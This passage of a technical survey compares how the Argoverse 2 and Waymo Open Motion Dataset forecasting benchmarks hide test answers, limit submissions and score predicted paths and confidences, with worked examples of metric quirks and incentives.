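If a third of the test scenes were like this, a model that remembered them would improve its overall score by 0.03. BANet led the next entry, QML, by the same amount on the AV2 leaderboard in December 2022 (1.92 against 1.95). Whether real models gain this much is unknown, because Poh and colleagues didn't test forecasting models and Lilja and colleagues measured only the Sensor Dataset. Adapting Poh and colleagues' experiment to AV2 could answer this question, because each scenario file includes the city's name and users can recover the scenario's location.

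Knowledge of particular streets is useful to a company whose cars drive them every day, but it doesn't help in a new city. A test that rewards this knowledge therefore overstates how well the model would do in a new city.

### From a test file to a score

For the main WOMD competition, Waymo releases the training and validation scenes with their futures. The test files stop after the one second of history and list the agents to forecast. Waymo's lidar data for the scenes also stop at the current time step. Otherwise, an entrant could find the cars in later scans and see where they went.

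Each mode that an entrant uploads for an agent must contain exactly 16 positions, two per second, starting half a second in the future. An entrant whose model forecasts ten positions per second therefore submits only every fifth one.

Entrants can easily get the timing wrong by sending the current position as the first of the 16, and Waymo warns about this on the competition page. The mistake makes every later position half a second late, so a car moving at 8 metres per second appears 4 metres behind its true position throughout, even if the forecast was perfect.

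The entrant compresses the predictions into an archive and uploads it. The server compares the predictions with the hidden tracks and calculates distance errors, miss rate, overlaps and precision scores for each type of road user at 3, 5 and 8 seconds. It ranks entries by the average soft mAP. An entrant may submit to the test set up to three times every 30 days, and uploads that fail with an error don't count toward this limit.

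Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* sets the same limit and the same 16 positions for the joint competition, where an entrant submits up to six joint forecasts for two interacting agents. Each forecast has one path for each agent and a single confidence for the pair, so the entrant can't later combine the best path for one agent with the best path for the other.

AV2's competition ran on EvalAI, a website that hosts evaluations for many research groups. Entrants downloaded the test scenarios, predicted the focal agents' paths and uploaded one file for all scenarios. The scoring script matches each forecast to its recorded track and returns eight averages: final error, average error and miss rate for one predicted path and for six, plus two measures that include confidence.

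Argoverse's *Terms and Conditions* allow two submissions a day and 100 in total. Teams that use extra accounts to get round the limit risk disqualification. The page covers several Argoverse tasks, including motion forecasting, and its dates are for the 2023 and 2024 competitions. Entrants had to send a report of at least one page on their method. There were no prizes, but the organisers presented selected work at a workshop of CVPR, a major computer vision conference.

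Under these rules, an AV2 team could use all 100 attempts in 50 days, while a WOMD team could make at most six in the same period. But Waymo's page gives no overall maximum. Its current leaderboard shows entries made since 18 March 2024, and a team making three every 30 days since then could have made about 100 by December 2026.

### What hidden futures prevent

The most obvious benefit of hiding the test futures is that developers can't train on them. If the futures were public, a model could store all the test tracks and reproduce them with no error.

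Hidden futures also make it hard to choose a model by its test error. A developer who trains 200 versions can compare all of them on the validation split, but can send only a few to the server. The developer can still use each returned score to guide the next design, so the best score from many attempts can overstate a model's accuracy.

Submission limits also make it impractical to extract the answers from the scores. In principle, an AV2 entrant could change the forecast for one car, upload the file again and see whether the average improved. But the script averages over 24,984 focal agents and rounds to four decimal places, so raising one car's final error by 10 metres changes the average by 0.0004 metres. At about one car per attempt, 100 attempts would reveal something about 100 cars, or 0.4% of the test set.

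The server receives only positions and confidences, so it can't check how an entrant produced them. The forecasts might come from one fast model, dozens of slow ones averaged together, or a program that links overlapping WOMD scenarios. AV2's required report gave the organisers some information about the method, though its accuracy depended on the entrants' honesty.

Hiding the futures does not stop developers from training on the test inputs. A developer could treat the first two of AV2's five observed seconds as history and the other three as the future, and so train on the same streets and even the same drivers that appear in the test. This would make the test scenes less new to the model, though it would not reveal the hidden six seconds.

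Most importantly, secrecy protects only the answers to particular scenes. It can't make up for the lack of geographic separation in both datasets.

### The competitions in 2026

WOMD still has a working hidden test. Waymo ran formal motion competitions every year from 2021 to 2025 but not in 2026. Its leaderboards remain open under the usual submission limit.

When Waymo opened the 2024 leaderboard, it changed how the server sorts tracks into types of manoeuvre, which slightly changed the precision scores. Older leaderboards keep the old values, so a small difference between a 2023 entry and a 2026 entry could come from the change in scoring.

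Argoverse still holds competitions, but on other tasks. Argoverse (2025) announced three for spring 2025. In 2026, it accepted scene-flow entries until 31 May and evaluated them on several datasets to encourage methods that generalise. Neither forecasting leaderboard uses more than one dataset. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to another 2026 competition, in which programs search driving logs for described situations. Argoverse hosts the scenario-mining leaderboard on EvalAI.

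The Argoverse team has published AV2's test futures, so the old forecasting leaderboard is no longer a hidden test, even if it still accepts uploads. Writing about AV2's maps, Yuan argued that nobody can build a fair test set from public ground truth, and therefore used only training and validation splits.

If a developer fixes the model first and runs the public test once, the result is as valid as one from a server, but readers have to take the developer's word for the procedure. They can place more trust in Argoverse 2 scores that the server recorded while the test futures were still secret. For a new model, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset offers the stronger safeguard against tuning on the test answers, despite its overlapping scenarios.

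## Scoring predicted positions

A scoring program compares the modes of each uploaded forecast with the track that the road user actually took. Both benchmarks report minADE, minFDE and miss rate, which measure how close the modes come to that track. With six modes, the confidences don't affect these three measures, but they do affect the ranking metrics, which are brier-minFDE for AV2 and soft mAP for WOMD.

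### Measuring one forecast

Let s(t) be the recorded position at time step t, and f_k(t) the position predicted in mode k for the same step. The bars |…| denote straight-line distance in metres, and min_k denotes the smallest value among the K modes.

- Minimum average displacement error: minADE = min_k (1/T) Σ_t |f_k(t) − s(t)|, where the sum runs over all T time steps.
- Minimum final displacement error: minFDE = min_k |f_k(T) − s(T)|, which uses only the last step.
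- Miss rate: the share of agents for which no mode ends close enough to s(T). AV2 sets the limit at 2 metres.

Suppose a model submits six modes for a car in AV2, and they end 0.8, 1.5, 2.6, 4.0, 6.1 and 9.0 metres from the car's true final position. The minFDE is the smallest of these distances, 0.8 metres. Two modes end within 2 metres, so the car does not count as a miss in the miss rate.

The minADE also depends on the path to each end point. If every mode's error grows steadily from zero, its error at step t is t/60 of its final error. The average error over the 60 steps is then 61/120 of the final error, or just over half, which gives a minADE of 0.41 metres.

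The six end points are on average 4.0 metres from the true end point, five times the minFDE. AV2 also reports each measure for K = 1, which uses only the most confident mode. If that is the mode ending 4.0 metres away, the car's final error for K = 1 is 4.0 metres, which counts as a miss.

Waymo's formulas take each minimum separately, so the minADE and minFDE can come from different modes. For example, the mode that ended 1.5 metres away might have stayed within 0.2 metres of the car for five seconds and drifted away only in the last second. Its average error of about 0.3 metres would then be the minADE, while the minFDE would still be 0.8 metres, from a different mode.

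minFDE and miss rate can rank two models in opposite orders over a whole test set. Suppose model A has a minFDE of 1.9 metres for each of four cars, while model B has 0.3 metres for three of them and 5.1 metres for the fourth. Model B has the lower average, 1.5 metres, but it misses a quarter of the cars and model A misses none. A miss counts the same whether the nearest mode is 3 or 30 metres away, so a few very bad forecasts can't dominate the miss rate. Ettinger and colleagues mention this tolerance of outliers as an advantage of the first Argoverse, which used miss rate as its primary metric.

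The two benchmarks also average differently. AV2 averages over all focal agents at 6 seconds, and almost nine in ten focal agents in its training split are ordinary vehicles. WOMD calculates each measure separately for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists at 3, 5 and 8 seconds, and researchers usually publish the mean of those nine values. A pedestrian's error at 3 seconds therefore affects a WOMD score far more than an AV2 score.

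This makes similar numbers misleading. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) reports a minFDE of 1.12 metres on WOMD for a model developed at Waymo, and *IMR* (Wang, Pan and Liu, 2026) reports 1.08 metres on AV2. The two models may differ a great deal in accuracy, because the WOMD figure mixes short and long forecasts and gives slow pedestrians a third of the weight.

### When a forecast counts as a miss

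AV2 accepts a predicted end point if it lies within 2 metres of the recorded one. WOMD uses a rectangle instead of a circle, with a tighter limit for errors to the side than for errors along the road user's direction of travel. An error of 3 metres to the side puts a car in another lane, while the same error along its lane means only a slight difference in speed.

Waymo's limits grow with the length of the forecast and with the road user's speed v at the moment of prediction. The server halves the limits below 1.4 metres per second, applies them in full above 11, and multiplies them by 0.5 + 0.5(v − 1.4)/(11 − 1.4) in between.

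| Forecast length | Limits above 11 m/s (sideways, lengthwise) | Limits below 1.4 m/s (sideways, lengthwise) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1 m, 2 m | 0.5 m, 1 m |
| 5 s | 1.8 m, 3.6 m | 0.9 m, 1.8 m |
| 8 s | 3 m, 6 m | 1.5 m, 3 m |

For a car travelling at 12 metres per second, WOMD's limits at 8 seconds are 6 metres lengthwise and 3 metres sideways, so a mode whose end point is 4 metres too far ahead and 0.5 metres to the side is a hit. The same end point would be a miss under AV2's rule, because the straight-line distance is √(4² + 0.5²) = 4.03 metres, about twice the radius of AV2's circle. It would also be a miss on WOMD if the car had been travelling at less than 4.6 metres per second, because the lengthwise limit would then be under 4 metres.

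WOMD's rule can also be stricter. For a pedestrian walking at 1.3 metres per second, a nearest mode that ends 1.8 metres to the side is inside AV2's circle but outside WOMD's rectangle, even at 8 seconds.

WOMD sets its error limits according to a car's initial speed, so they are tight for cars that are about to pull away. Suppose a car waits at a light for 2 seconds, then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. After 8 seconds in total, it has covered 36 metres. A forecast in which it sets off half a second later puts it at 30.25 metres, which is 5.75 metres short. This counts as a miss because the lengthwise limit for an initially stationary car is 3 metres. The same error would count as a hit if the car had initially been moving at 12 metres per second.

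Waymo has published two versions of this rule. In the 2021 paper, Ettinger and colleagues define "lengthwise" by the agent's heading at the moment of prediction, while Waymo's competition page uses the direction of the recorded track at the time being scored. The two definitions differ when a car turns. If a car approaches at 12 metres per second, slows down and turns left, a forecast that is 4 metres too far along the new road is a hit by the competition page's definition, because the error is lengthwise, but a miss by the paper's definition, because the error is sideways.

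The paper also scales the two limits by separate components of the speed, while the competition page scales both by the same speed. If the paper measures these components relative to the car's heading, the sideways component is close to zero and the sideways limit at 8 seconds stays at 1.5 metres for any car. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes the rectangle as the competition page does, so the page's version is probably the one in use. Anyone who programs the rule from the paper will get different miss rates for turning cars.

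Scaling by speed partly addresses the concern that Wilson and colleagues raised about AV2, that a small error on a pedestrian may matter more than a large one on a vehicle. With a fixed 2-metre circle, their method of copying similar past tracks missed 17% of pedestrians and 70% of vehicles. Tighter limits make it harder to score a hit on slow road users' positions, but they still don't measure how dangerous an error is. A forecast that is 1.4 metres to the side of a pedestrian walking along the kerb may put that person in the path of traffic, yet it counts as a hit on AV2 and, at 8 seconds, on WOMD.

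### What best-of-six scoring encourages

Only the closest mode counts, so the mode in the first example that ends 9 metres away could pass through a wall or into oncoming traffic without changing any of the three measures. An absurd mode can hurt the score only by taking up one of the six places.

A developer therefore scores best by spreading the modes over the likely futures, but the best spread depends on the measure. Suppose a car has a 95% chance of ending on an 8-metre stretch of the main road and a 5% chance of ending on an 8-metre stretch of a side road, with every point on a stretch equally likely. If n modes are evenly spaced along a stretch, the average distance to the nearest one is 2/n metres. Under AV2's miss rule, each mode covers 4 metres of road.

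| Modes on main road | Modes on side road | Expected minFDE | Expected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.48 m | 2.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.53 m | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.67 m | 0% |

Putting five modes on the main road gives the lowest minFDE, because most cars go there and a fifth mode there makes the forecast slightly more precise. But moving one of them to the side road removes the remaining misses. The model has the same information about the driver in all three rows.

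Knoche and colleagues showed how large this effect is on WOMD. They trained one model to forecast a full probability distribution of positions, drew 3,000 samples from it for each forecast, and chose six end points in two ways. To lower minFDE, they adjusted the six points to minimize the average distance from a sample to its nearest point. To increase hits, they repeatedly picked the point that would count as a hit for the most samples not yet covered. The two methods scored very differently on the test set.

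| Six end points chosen for | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small distances | 1.03 m | 12.0% |
| Many hits | 1.33 m | 9.0% |

The 12 other results in their comparison have a minFDE between 1.05 and 1.18 metres and a miss rate between 10.8% and 13.5%. Choosing different end points from the same model therefore changes both measures by more than they vary across those 12 results. Some competitors make a similar choice by training separate models. One version of a method called IMPACT has a minFDE of 1.05 metres and a miss rate of 12.7%, while another has a minFDE of 1.15 metres and a miss rate of 11.4%.

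Knoche and colleagues chose the points for 3, 5 and 8 seconds separately, so their six modes need not be possible paths. One mode could be on the left-hand road at 3 seconds and far down the right-hand road at 8 seconds without affecting minFDE, because the server takes a new minimum at each time. A model can therefore get a leading minFDE without forecasting any path that a car could follow. Knoche and colleagues intend their method for testing the forecast distribution and say that it isn't suitable for steering a car.

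Allowing more modes can also lower the error even when the model has learned nothing more about where the car will stop. If every end point on an 8-metre stretch is equally likely, the nearest of six evenly spaced modes is 0.33 metres away on average, and the nearest of twelve is 0.17 metres away. Ettinger and colleagues found the same tendency in their best baseline on WOMD. Its minADE kept improving as they allowed more modes, but its mAP, which penalises confident wrong modes, was highest with three modes for forecasts of 3 and 5 seconds and with six for 8 seconds.

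A minFDE is therefore meaningful only together with its K. On AV2, Wang and colleagues report that their method has a final error of 1.08 metres with six modes and 3.54 metres with one. It misses 12% of focal agents with six modes and 51% with one, so even for one of the leading methods, the most confident forecast is more than 2 metres off at six seconds for about half of them.

### Scoring several road users together

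The measures so far treat each road user separately, but a planner needs to know which futures can happen together. Joint scoring uses the same distances in a different order. For N agents, separate scoring finds the best mode for each agent and then averages the errors:

(1/N) Σ_i min_k |f_k,i(T) − s_i(T)|

Joint scoring averages the errors within each joint forecast and then picks the best one:

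min_k (1/N) Σ_i |f_k,i(T) − s_i(T)|

Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, describe the difference as swapping the minimum and the average.

In the earlier example, car A is turning left across the path of an oncoming car, B. Each car would end up in one of two places, 24 metres apart, depending on whether it goes first or waits. In the recording, A goes first and B waits. A model produces two joint forecasts, each of which is off by 0.5 metres for any car whose manoeuvre it predicts correctly.

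| Forecast | Error for A | Error for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | 0.5 m | 24 m | 12.25 m |
| Both wait | 24 m | 0.5 m | 12.25 m |

When the cars are scored separately, the model has a minFDE of 0.5 metres and no misses, because one forecast is right about A and the other is right about B. Its joint minFDE is 12.25 metres. In one forecast the cars collide, and in the other they both wait. A model that submitted "A goes, B waits" and "A waits, B goes" would score 0.5 metres on both measures.

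With six forecasts, however, a model could submit all four combinations of going and waiting and get a joint minFDE of 0.5 metres without having learned that one car must yield. Three cars with two options each have eight combinations and five cars have 32, too many for six forecasts to cover. For two agents, only a score that uses the confidences can penalise the model for giving a crash the same probability as an orderly crossing.

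Waymo scores an interacting pair in WOMD as a miss unless at least one joint forecast places both agents within their limits.

AV2's multi-agent version can have more agents. An entrant submits six "worlds", each containing one future for every scored agent, and the "best" world is the one with the lowest average final error. *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate* (2024) gives the formula for the benchmark's main distance measure, avgMinFDE, which is the same as the joint formula above. *DECAMP* (2025) defines the corresponding miss rate, actorMR, as the share of agents in the best world whose final error is above the threshold.

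These definitions treat a partly correct forecast differently. If the best AV2 world is right about only one of two cars, AV2 counts half the agents as misses, whereas WOMD counts a complete miss unless another joint forecast got both right. A serious mistake can also be hard to see in AV2's average when the scene is busy, because a 12-metre error for one agent adds 6 metres to the average for two agents but only 1.5 metres for eight.

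### Counting collisions between forecasts

Waymo also reports an overlap rate, which measures how often a forecast makes one road user run into another. The server takes the most confident forecast and places a box of the road user's size at each predicted position, using successive positions to set the box's direction. It then checks whether the box touches that of any other road user that was visible when the prediction was made. One or more contacts count as a single overlap.

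In the standard competition, the other road users follow their recorded tracks, which can penalise a reasonable forecast. Suppose a model predicts that car A will turn first while car B waits, but in the recording B went first. The predicted A may then overlap with the recorded B, even though the two cars don't collide in the model's own forecast. A model that predicts both cars will wait would usually produce no overlap, even though it is wrong about one of them. A low overlap rate can therefore result from predicting too little movement.

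For interacting pairs, Waymo's rules also check whether the two predicted agents overlap with each other. Seff and colleagues instead describe the official metric as comparing forecasts only with recorded tracks, so they calculated a separate rate for collisions between the two predicted agents. Overlap rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

Waymo's measure counts only the most confident forecast, so the other five can contain any number of collisions without affecting the score. Weng and colleagues also average over all forecasts, which avoids this problem.

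AV2's multi-agent competition has a similar measure, which *FFINet* (2023) lists as the actor collision rate. The AV2 forecasting data don't include the sizes of road users, but Wilson and colleagues suggest that researchers can make reasonable assumptions about size from the object type. Any AV2 collision count therefore depends on those assumptions as well as on the forecasts.

### How much joint scoring changes the results

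Ettinger and colleagues compared two versions of a simple recurrent network on WOMD's interactive validation set, one trained to forecast the two agents separately and the other to forecast them together. They scored both with joint metrics. For vehicles, both versions had a minADE of 0.65 metres over 3 seconds. Joint training reduced it from 1.66 to 1.59 metres over 5 seconds, and from 4.16 to 3.81 metres over 8 seconds. The benefit probably grows because the interaction is 3 to 5 seconds away when the forecast starts, and its effect on the cars' positions builds gradually.

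*MotionLM* tests more directly whether agents should respond to each other during a forecast. The model builds two paths in half-second steps, choosing each step from 169 possible movements. In its normal form, each agent's next step depends on what the other has done so far. In the most restricted version, the model uses information about the other agent only at the start, then completes the two paths independently.

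With eight copies of the model combined, the joint minFDE was 2.06 metres in the restricted form and 1.98 metres in the normal form, a 4% reduction. The joint miss rate fell from 42.2% to 40.9%. In a similar comparison, the share of scenes in which the two predicted agents collided fell from 4.0% to 2.9%, a reduction of more than a quarter. In one scene, a turning car hit a cyclist in the separate forecasts but yielded in the joint forecast. Distance errors reflect little of this improvement, because colliding paths may each need to change by only a few metres or a second to become safe.

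Seff and colleagues also report both separate and joint scores on the interactive validation set. Their forecasts for individual agents had a minFDE of 1.22 metres and a miss rate of 14%, while their joint forecasts had a minFDE of 1.98 metres and a miss rate of 41%. If the model missed each agent independently 14% of the time, it would miss at least one of the two in 26% of scenes. The rest of the increase, from 26% to 41%, would then come mainly from having to get both right in the same forecast. The comparison is approximate because Waymo groups pairs by their less common type of road user and the two tests may use different numbers of model copies.

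The number of forecasts also strongly affects joint scores. A single copy of *MotionLM* had a joint minFDE of 4.80 metres with one sampled future per scene, 3.85 with two and 3.21 with four. With 512 samples, which the program reduces to six forecasts, the joint minFDE was 2.39 metres.

Weng and colleagues compared separate and joint scores for existing methods on recordings of pedestrians, using 20 forecasts per scene. The recordings came from two standard collections, known together as ETH/UCY, and from Stanford University drone footage. Joint errors were roughly twice as large as separate ones, but the gap depended strongly on the number of people. For a method called AgentFormer, joint scoring raised the final error from 0.75 to 0.79 metres in scenes averaging 1.4 pedestrians, and from 0.45 to 1.31 metres in scenes averaging 25.7.

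Joint scoring also changed which methods looked best. The table gives average final errors on ETH/UCY for three existing methods and for a version of AgentFormer that Weng and colleagues trained with an additional joint objective.

| Method | Scored separately | Scored jointly |
|---|---|---|
| MemoNet | 0.362 m | 0.866 m |
| AgentFormer | 0.393 m | 0.749 m |
| View Vertically | 0.398 m | 0.734 m |
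| Joint AgentFormer | 0.414 m | 0.672 m |

Among these four, the ranking by joint error is the exact reverse of the ranking by separate error. Several weaker methods did badly on both measures. The additional objective also reduced AgentFormer's average collision rate from 6.3% to 5.3% of pedestrians, compared with 0.5% in the recordings. These results come from crowds of pedestrians without a road map, so the effect may differ in size on AV2 or WOMD, but its cause is the same.

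Despite such findings, researchers have paid more attention to forecasting each agent separately. In 2023, Seff and colleagues counted 71 published entries on WOMD's standard leaderboard and 14 on the interactive one.

Some methods have done well in AV2's joint competition without forecasting agents jointly. *FutureNet-LOF* (2024) forecasts agents separately and then puts every agent's first mode into the first world, every second mode into the second, and so on. It still clearly outperformed FJMP, a method designed to model interactions. This could be because many of AV2's scored agents have little influence on each other, or because FJMP's individual forecasts were much less accurate.

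In more recent results tabulated by Wang and colleagues, *IMR* and *FutureNet-LOF* are almost equal when they forecast a single focal agent, with a minFDE of 1.08 and 1.07 metres respectively. In the multi-agent competition, *IMR* has an avgMinFDE of 1.08 metres and *FutureNet-LOF* 1.25 metres. The difference is much smaller with only one world, where *IMR* scores 2.29 metres and *FutureNet-LOF* 2.34 metres. One would expect this pattern if pairing modes by number often combines futures that don't belong together, though the entries may also differ in other ways.

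*IMR* scores 1.08 metres in both the single-agent and multi-agent competitions. This doesn't show that forecasting several agents is as easy as forecasting one, because the multi-agent competition includes easier tracks as well as the focal agent, which is the most interesting track in each scene. With a single forecast, *IMR*'s error is 3.54 metres for focal agents and averages 2.29 metres for the larger group.

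Wang and colleagues report first place in the multi-agent competition, although an older method, QCNeXt, has a lower avgMinFDE (1.02 metres) and a lower miss rate (13% against 15%). *IMR* leads because the ranking metric also depends on the confidence in the best world. Collision rates hardly differ between entries. Rounded to whole percentages, they are 1% for five of the six methods compared and 2% for *FutureNet-LOF*.

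## Scoring the model's confidence

A six-mode forecast is of limited use to a planner unless it also gives the probability of each mode. Suppose an oncoming car turns across the self-driving car's path in one of the six modes. A planner that braked for every such mode would hardly get through a busy junction, but one that considered only the most likely mode would sometimes fail to brake for a car that does turn. If the penalty is 1 for braking and 100 for failing to brake when the car turns, the planner should brake whenever the probability of the turn is above 1%. The model's confidences are supposed to supply that probability.

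They can also show when the forecast as a whole is unreliable. Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction*, the page for another forecasting competition, explains that a car may need to drive more cautiously or ask a person for help when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold.

### How Argoverse came to score probabilities

Argoverse initially ranked entries by minFDE. According to Wilson and colleagues, later competitions on the first dataset used miss rate and then a final error weighted by probability. Scores on the two newer measures improved while minFDE stayed almost flat. The models may have become better at covering the possible futures and estimating how likely each one is, or teams may just have focused on whichever measure decided the ranking.

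AV2 ranks entries by brier-minFDE, which is minFDE + (1 − p)², where p is the confidence in the closest mode. For example, if model A's closest mode ends 0.8 metres from the true position with confidence 0.10, it scores 0.8 + 0.9² = 1.61. If model B's ends 1.2 metres away with confidence 0.60, it scores 1.2 + 0.4² = 1.36. Model B ranks higher, although its closest mode ends 0.4 metres farther from the true position. The penalty can't exceed 1, so better confidences can't make up for more than a metre of extra error.

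AV2's scoring script finds the closest mode by distance alone and then looks up its confidence, so splitting confidence between near-duplicates increases the penalty. One mode with a confidence of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.16, but if two almost identical modes share that confidence equally, the penalty rises to 0.49.

The penalty therefore weakens the incentive minFDE creates to place modes close together. Suppose a car will stop somewhere on a 4-metre stretch of road, with every point equally likely. If n evenly spaced modes share the confidence equally, the average distance to the nearest one is 1/n metres and the penalty is (1 − 1/n)². The sum of the two is 1.00 with one mode, 0.75 with two, 0.78 with three and 0.86 with six, so two modes are best. On an 8-metre stretch, the distances double and six modes are best, with a total of 1.03.

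Subtracting minFDE from brier-minFDE gives an entry's average penalty. The table shows this penalty for five entries on the December 2022 AV2 leaderboard, calculated from the scores Wilson and colleagues list.

| Entry | minFDE | brier-minFDE | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANet | 1.36 | 1.92 | 0.56 |
| QML | 1.39 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| GANet (single model) | 1.34 | 1.96 | 0.62 |
| GoRela | 1.48 | 2.01 | 0.53 |
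| THOMAS | 1.51 | 2.16 | 0.65 |

GANet had the lowest minFDE of the five but ranked behind BANet and QML because of its confidences. A model that treated all six modes as equally likely, with a confidence of 1/6 each, would have a penalty of 0.69, only slightly worse than THOMAS's.

Scoring the confidences also changes the order of some later models. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) lists a minFDE of 1.29 metres for QCNet and 1.37 metres for MTR++, which combines several copies of a model, but MTR++ has the better brier-minFDE, 1.88 against 1.91.

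### Why honest probabilities can score worse

AV2's penalty is named after the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. For a forecast with several possible outcomes, the full Brier score adds (1 − p)² for the outcome that happened and p² for each outcome that didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* calls the Brier score strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true probabilities.

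AV2 uses only the first of these terms. With two modes, the second mode's confidence is 1 − p, so the missing term is also (1 − p)². The AV2 penalty is then exactly half the full score, and reporting the true probabilities still minimizes the expected penalty.

With three or more modes, it may not be. Suppose a model knows that its three modes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being closest to the recorded track. If it reports those values, its expected penalty is

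0.6 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.324.

If it reports 2/3, 1/3 and 0 instead, its expected penalty is

0.6 × (1/3)² + 0.3 × (2/3)² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.300.

The dishonest report scores better on AV2. It would do worse on the full Brier score, at 0.556 against 0.540, because the terms AV2 omits would penalise the two remaining confidences for being too high.

To see where the incentive comes from, let q be a mode's true probability and p its reported confidence. Raising p by a small amount e lowers the expected penalty by about 2q(1 − p)e. At the honest values, where p = q, this reduction is 0.48e for the first mode and 0.18e for the third, so moving confidence from the third mode to the first lowers the expected penalty. Adding confidence to the third mode continues to give the smallest reduction until that mode's confidence reaches zero.

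The same calculation gives the best report for other sets of true probabilities.

| True probabilities (%) | Best report (%) | Penalty if honest | Lowest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 61.3, 35.5, 3.2 | 0.400 | 0.387 |
| 60, 30, 10 | 66.7, 33.3, 0 | 0.324 | 0.300 |
| 30, 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 50, 25, 25, 0, 0, 0 | 0.646 | 0.600 |

The derivation assumes that the confidences sum to 1. Without this constraint, an entrant could give every mode a confidence of 1 and avoid any penalty. AV2's evaluation code prevents this by calling the scoring function with normalisation switched on, which scales the six confidences to sum to 1.

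Setting a mode's confidence to zero doesn't affect minFDE or miss rate, because the mode stays in the submission. But it would affect the planner in the first example. If the oncoming car's turn is the mode with a 10% chance, the model that scores best on AV2 assigns it a probability of zero, and the planner doesn't brake.

An entrant could exploit this rule by adjusting the confidences of a finished model. In the last row of the table, that would lower the penalty by 0.046, more than BANet's 0.03 lead over QML. The formula shows that the incentive exists, but not that any team has acted on it. The adjustment helps only if the model's probabilities are good to begin with, since raising confidence in the wrong mode worsens the score.

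### How Waymo's precision score works

WOMD's ranking metric treats forecasting like object detection, in which a program marks objects in an image and gives each mark a confidence. Waymo calculates mean average precision (mAP) separately for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and for forecasts of 3, 5 and 8 seconds. Each calculation has five steps:

1. Sort the agents into eight buckets by the shape of their recorded future: stationary, straight, straight-left, straight-right, left, right, left U-turn and right U-turn.
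2. Label each mode as a hit or a miss, using the same speed-dependent limits as for the miss rate.
3. For each agent, count the most confident hit as a true positive. Count every miss as a false positive, and any further hits too.
4. Put all modes in the bucket in order of confidence. At each place in the list, calculate precision (the share of modes so far that are true positives) and recall (the share of agents that have had a true positive so far).
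5. Calculate the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the bucket's average precision (AP), and average it over the buckets.

Soft mAP changes only the third step. It ignores further hits instead of counting them as false positives.

For example, a bucket might hold two agents. Agent A has hits with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and a miss at 0.2. Agent B has a miss at 0.8 and a hit at 0.5.

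| Confidence | Mode | Precision for AP | Precision for soft AP | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A, first hit | 1/1 | 1/1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | B, miss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 0.6 | A, second hit | 1/3 | ignored | 50% |
| 0.5 | B, first hit | 2/4 | 2/3 | 100% |
| 0.2 | A, miss | 2/5 | 2/4 | 100% |

Before measuring the area, Waymo's program smooths the curve by giving each level of recall the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one. This smoothed precision is 1 for the first half of the recall range. For the second half, it is 0.5 under the ordinary rule and 0.667 under the soft rule. AP is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and soft AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.83.

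The last miss doesn't affect either result because both agents have already had a true positive. A model can therefore include an unlikely future with little or no loss in score if it ranks that future low enough. AV2's penalty differs because any confidence the model gives to an unlikely future has to come from the others.

Ordinary mAP penalises agent A's second hit even though it is also close to what happened. Two modes in the same lane at slightly different speeds can be useful information for a planner. Waymo has soft mAP scores only for entries made since 9 March 2022, and by the 2023 competition it was ranking entries by soft mAP. The miss rate is now the secondary metric.

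Near-duplicate modes are still risky under Soft mAP. If a model predicts two modes along the left-hand road and the car goes straight, both count as false positives. Many WOMD entrants therefore spread their modes out in post-processing.

### A U-turn counts as much as driving straight

Every bucket has the same weight, however few agents it contains. If 7,000 vehicles in a test set drive straight and 50 make a left U-turn, each bucket still determines an eighth of the vehicle score. On average, one U-turning vehicle therefore counts 140 times as much as one going straight. Raising the U-turn AP from 0.1 to 0.3 for all three forecast lengths would add 0.2/8 = 0.025 to the vehicle score and about 0.008 to the overall score.

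Ettinger and colleagues wanted a metric that balanced common and rare behaviour. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) support that aim, arguing that rare types of track can matter more for safety. But they point out that Waymo's buckets ignore changes in speed, so a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian and one that cruises along an empty road both count as "straight". They therefore also group tracks by how far a simple extrapolation of past motion, made with a Kalman filter, ends from the true position.

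Waymo's program chooses the bucket by what the agent did rather than what the model predicted. This weakens the penalty for predicting a rare manoeuvre too often. If the model predicts a U-turn and the agent goes straight or turns left, the error counts not in the U-turn bucket but in the straight or left-turn bucket, where it is one error among many.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that 100 cars approach a junction in the same way, then 95 turn left and 5 make a U-turn. A model gives every car one accurate mode for each option, with a confidence of 0.95 for the left turn and 0.05 for the U-turn. The left-turn bucket has an AP of 1. In the U-turn bucket, five misses rank above the five hits, so precision never exceeds 0.5. The AP there is 0.5, and the average over the two buckets is 0.75.

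Suppose a second model reverses the probabilities, giving 0.05 to the left turn and 0.95 to the U-turn. The left-turn bucket has an AP of 0.5 and the U-turn bucket an AP of 1, so the average is again 0.75. Soft AP gives the same result because no car has two hits. But AV2's expected penalty is 0.05 for the first model and 0.86 for the second.

In the real test set, the result would also depend on the other cars in the two buckets. But the example shows that soft mAP doesn't reliably reward a model for assigning higher confidence to the more common manoeuvre, although a planner needs that information.

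Small buckets also make scores sensitive to the 2024 change in how the server sorts tracks. Moving a few cars into or out of a small bucket can noticeably change its AP, though Waymo describes the effect on mAP as marginal. The change doesn't affect distance errors or miss rates, which don't use the buckets.

### Whether mAP measures calibration

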